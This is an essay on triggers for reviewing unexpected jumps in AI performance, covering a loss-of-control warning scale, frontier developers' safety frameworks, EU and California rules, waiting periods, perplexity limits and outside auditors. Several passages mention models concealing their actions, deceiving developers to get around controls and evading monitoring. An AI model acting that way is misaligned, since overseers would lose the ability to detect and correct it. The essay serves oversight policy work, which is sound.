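Few flags warrant all seven steps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* takes a method that intelligence agencies use to match their response to the strength of a warning and adapts it to AI systems that escape human control. Its scale runs from level 0, with no warning signs, to level 5, where the controls have failed. At level 1, signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. Level 3 covers consistent patterns across different uses, and level 4 covers either strategic concealment or measurable harm.

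The levels rise with the kind of evidence and how widely it appears. A performance trigger needs the same approach, because the size of a jump alone is a poor guide to its importance. One possible scale is:

| Evidence so far | Depth of review | Use of the system meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| One score past the margin | A day's work: save the records, repeat the test, read the scoring program | Normal |
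| The gain repeats, or appears on unrelated tests | A week or two: look for cheating and attribute the gain | Normal, but no wider access |
| A real gain in an ability that a safety claim depends on | Several weeks: all seven steps, with an outside reader | Restricted |
| Signs of concealment, or harm in real use | A full outside audit | Paused where the danger lies |

A case can start at any row. For example, a staff member's report that a model hid its actions should go straight to the last row.

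### What existing rules respond to

Rules for AI developers have four kinds of trigger: a surprise, a fixed level of ability, an input such as computing power, or harm.

| Rule | Responds to | Would a sudden jump start a review? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourfold rule (historical) | Inputs | Only at the next round of tests |
| Anthropic's reporting triggers, version 3.4 | Ability or risk compared with earlier models | Yes, if Anthropic judges the difference significant |
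| Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" | Surprise, measured by pace | Yes, if progress doubles and AI is a plausible cause |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Fixed levels, plus pace for self-improvement | Only if the jump reaches a level |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Fixed levels | Only if the jump reaches a level |
| EU code of practice | Inputs, harm and changes that undermine the safety case | Yes, if it undermines the safety case |
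| California's SB 53 | Inputs, new releases and harm | Not by itself |

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required new tests for dangerous capabilities whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. If it grows ninefold a year, as in the policy's later example of normal progress, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months. At double that pace it takes under four months, so faster growth triggers tests sooner. The policy also required tests every three months, an interval Anthropic lengthened to six months in October 2024.

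The tests were meant to leave a buffer, so that a model that passed would stay below the danger level until its effective compute had grown sixfold. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) records that the tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer. The company explained that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then rising smoothly with scale. A sudden jump in performance breaks that assumption, so the rule was least reliable in the case a performance trigger is meant to catch.

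Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, the company must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks, from misaligned behaviour or automated research, that "significantly exceed" those of all the models already analysed.

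These triggers compare a new model with its predecessors instead of with a forecast. They would cover a large improvement that everyone expected, which a trigger based on unexpected performance would miss. But they would not require an analysis of a small model that did far better than anyone forecast if a larger model was already stronger. The policy does not quantify "significantly". The 30 days run from Anthropic's determination, not from the day staff start using the model, so a company that is slow to reach a conclusion gets more time.

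Outside review has a narrower trigger. Anthropic must arrange one when a Risk Report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated research and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need. The trust can also ask for one. Neither provision covers the analyses published between reports, so the public may first learn of a jump in performance from a document that no outsider has reviewed.

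OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set levels of dangerous ability and attach safeguards to them. Karnofsky quotes one level from Google's 2024 framework as "Capable of significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". An early version of OpenAI's framework referred to a model that provides "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training who wants to make such a weapon. Karnofsky objected that such loose wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation in designing the tests. It also leaves room for argument once a model is close to the level.

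Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the highest level for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The pace test has a baseline and a margin, like a performance trigger. But the margin is fivefold, far above METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic, and the developer may have advanced a generation or more by the time several months have passed.

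The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Under the code, they report serious incidents and update their safety report when they have reason to think its argument no longer holds, for instance because the model's abilities have changed materially. This update requirement could cover a sudden gain in ability from new tools, which the training threshold would miss. But the developer would have to notice the gain first, and a performance trigger would alert them to it.

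California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and tell the state within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. An unexpectedly high score is not an incident. However, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls is one if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a review might uncover similar behavior.

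### Karnofsky's criteria for a tripwire

Karnofsky set out five criteria for a good tripwire, by which he means a fixed threshold for strong safeguards. Unexpectedly strong performance alone meets few of them.

1. *The ability has a plausible link to a threat.* A jump in hacking skill has one. A jump in translation usually doesn't.
2. *The safeguards may be hard to put in place.* Karnofsky reserves advance commitments for costly measures that need long preparation, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. Cheap measures can start as soon as a risk seems at all plausible.
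3. *The potential damage is very high.* He looked for a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion, even after society has responded.
4. *The description can guide the design of a limit eval.* "Better than forecast" describes no particular ability, so there is nothing to design a test around.
5. *The ability might emerge relatively soon.* Karnofsky called predictions of this kind fraught. A performance trigger is useful here because it responds when the prediction was wrong.

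A performance trigger therefore works badly as a tripwire, and it should not by itself oblige a developer to adopt costly safeguards. But a review is one of the cheap measures that the second criterion leaves out, and it can show when a limit eval is due. Suppose a review costs $10 million and would halve the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The review pays for itself if that chance was above 0.02 percent to begin with. Few jumps in translation skill would carry that much risk, but many jumps in cyberattack or weapons skills might.

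"Dramatic acceleration" meets the criteria better than surprise in general, because a dramatic speed-up of AI research is one of the six tripwires Karnofsky sketched.

### Amodei's waiting period

By late 2026 the debate had moved from testing models to slowing their development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself.

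Under the speed limit, developers could not use a much stronger new model to improve its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend that period, according to the passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026). Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, triggered by "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Amodei said the delay could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

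The waiting period would catch a sudden jump in a new model without a forecast, because every model that advances the frontier has to wait. It would not catch an existing model that improved through better tools. It also restricts only research on future models, so a company could sell the new model to customers on the first day.

Whether the delay is long enough depends on how thorough the review must be. Fourteen days would be enough to repeat the result and look for cheating. METR's study of Anthropic took 77 days, which fits only towards the upper end of Amodei's range.

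The sharpest criticism came from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of advanced AI. Lifland, writing for the group, supports waiting periods but thinks these are too short. The group's model predicts that waits of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept up its 14-day waits throughout, they would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic also postponed one training run by six weeks, which would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

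*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. This explanation implies that a wait matters more after a sudden jump. Going without a model that is five months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview was, would slow researchers much more than going without an ordinary release. The estimates are average delays over many models, so they may understate how well a wait works after a sudden jump, when a review is most needed.

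The AI Futures Project would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Among measures short of that, it favours limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research over blocking models that reach certain abilities without matching safeguards. Such a limit applies to the inputs to research, so it could make jumps in performance rarer but would not reveal one that had happened.

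### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed agreed limits on how capable AI may become. They wanted developers to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a yardstick in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

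The yardstick concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = 1 ÷ typical probability that the model gave to the next piece of text

"Typical" here means the geometric mean. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

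Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities appear mainly when models get better at this kind of prediction. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, and admitting that "I don’t know what those capabilities will be". If the logarithm is natural, crossing that range means raising the typical probability from 49.7 to 50.7 percent. Developers would agree not to pass a set value until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone.

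The proposal is a fixed threshold that would stop a developer at a point where new abilities seem likely, without anyone having to guess which ones. It would have missed one of the largest past jumps. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), chief science officer Jared Kaplan said that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives figures from Anthropic's internal capability index, and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3.

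| OpenAI models compared | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | Roughly the same | 127 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower (better) for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A gain of 22 points is about 19 months of progress at the pace of Anthropic's models before Mythos Preview. A limit on loss would have missed almost all of that gain, and it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

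Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved enormously by GPT-6.2. Perplexity therefore reveals only the jumps that come from pretraining.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the capability of the best such models overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed for the leading companies, but if it held for them, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

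Kaplan also objected that a developer could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, gave the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text poorly. They still thought a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing progress.

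Comparing perplexity across companies is hard even if everyone is honest. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens, which lowers the perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.56. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters would remove this difference, but the companies would also need to use the same test passages.

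Kaplan's most serious objection is that if only pretraining had a limit, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan suggested also tracking models' overall ability after all training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

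Perplexity might work better as a baseline than as a limit. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A developer could use loss to forecast the finished model's score and start a review if the actual score was far higher. If OpenAI had forecast from loss alone, o1 would have scored about 15 points above its baseline. The review would then have traced the gap to reinforcement learning, the stage that a perplexity limit doesn't cover.

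### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before the standards exist.

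An auditor who visits once a year would learn of a sudden jump in a model's performance too late to affect how the company used the model. To learn of it in time, the auditor needs either continuous access to results or a rule requiring the company to report jumps. Anthropic plans to host evaluators who would have something closer to continuous access. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises them access comparable to that of the company's own risk staff. They would monitor measures such as how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. A fast rise in AI's share of the research could alert them before a new model had any scores.

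A performance trigger could require a company to call the auditor. The company would file its forecast with the auditor before training a model and report the result within a few days of the first full test. The auditor would then compare the two, and would need to examine the model itself only if the result exceeded the forecast by more than the set margin.

The auditors' independence is harder to arrange because the companies hire them. Anthropic's policy already has usable rules for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a report, and it is not allowed to stop them from criticising how it treated them.
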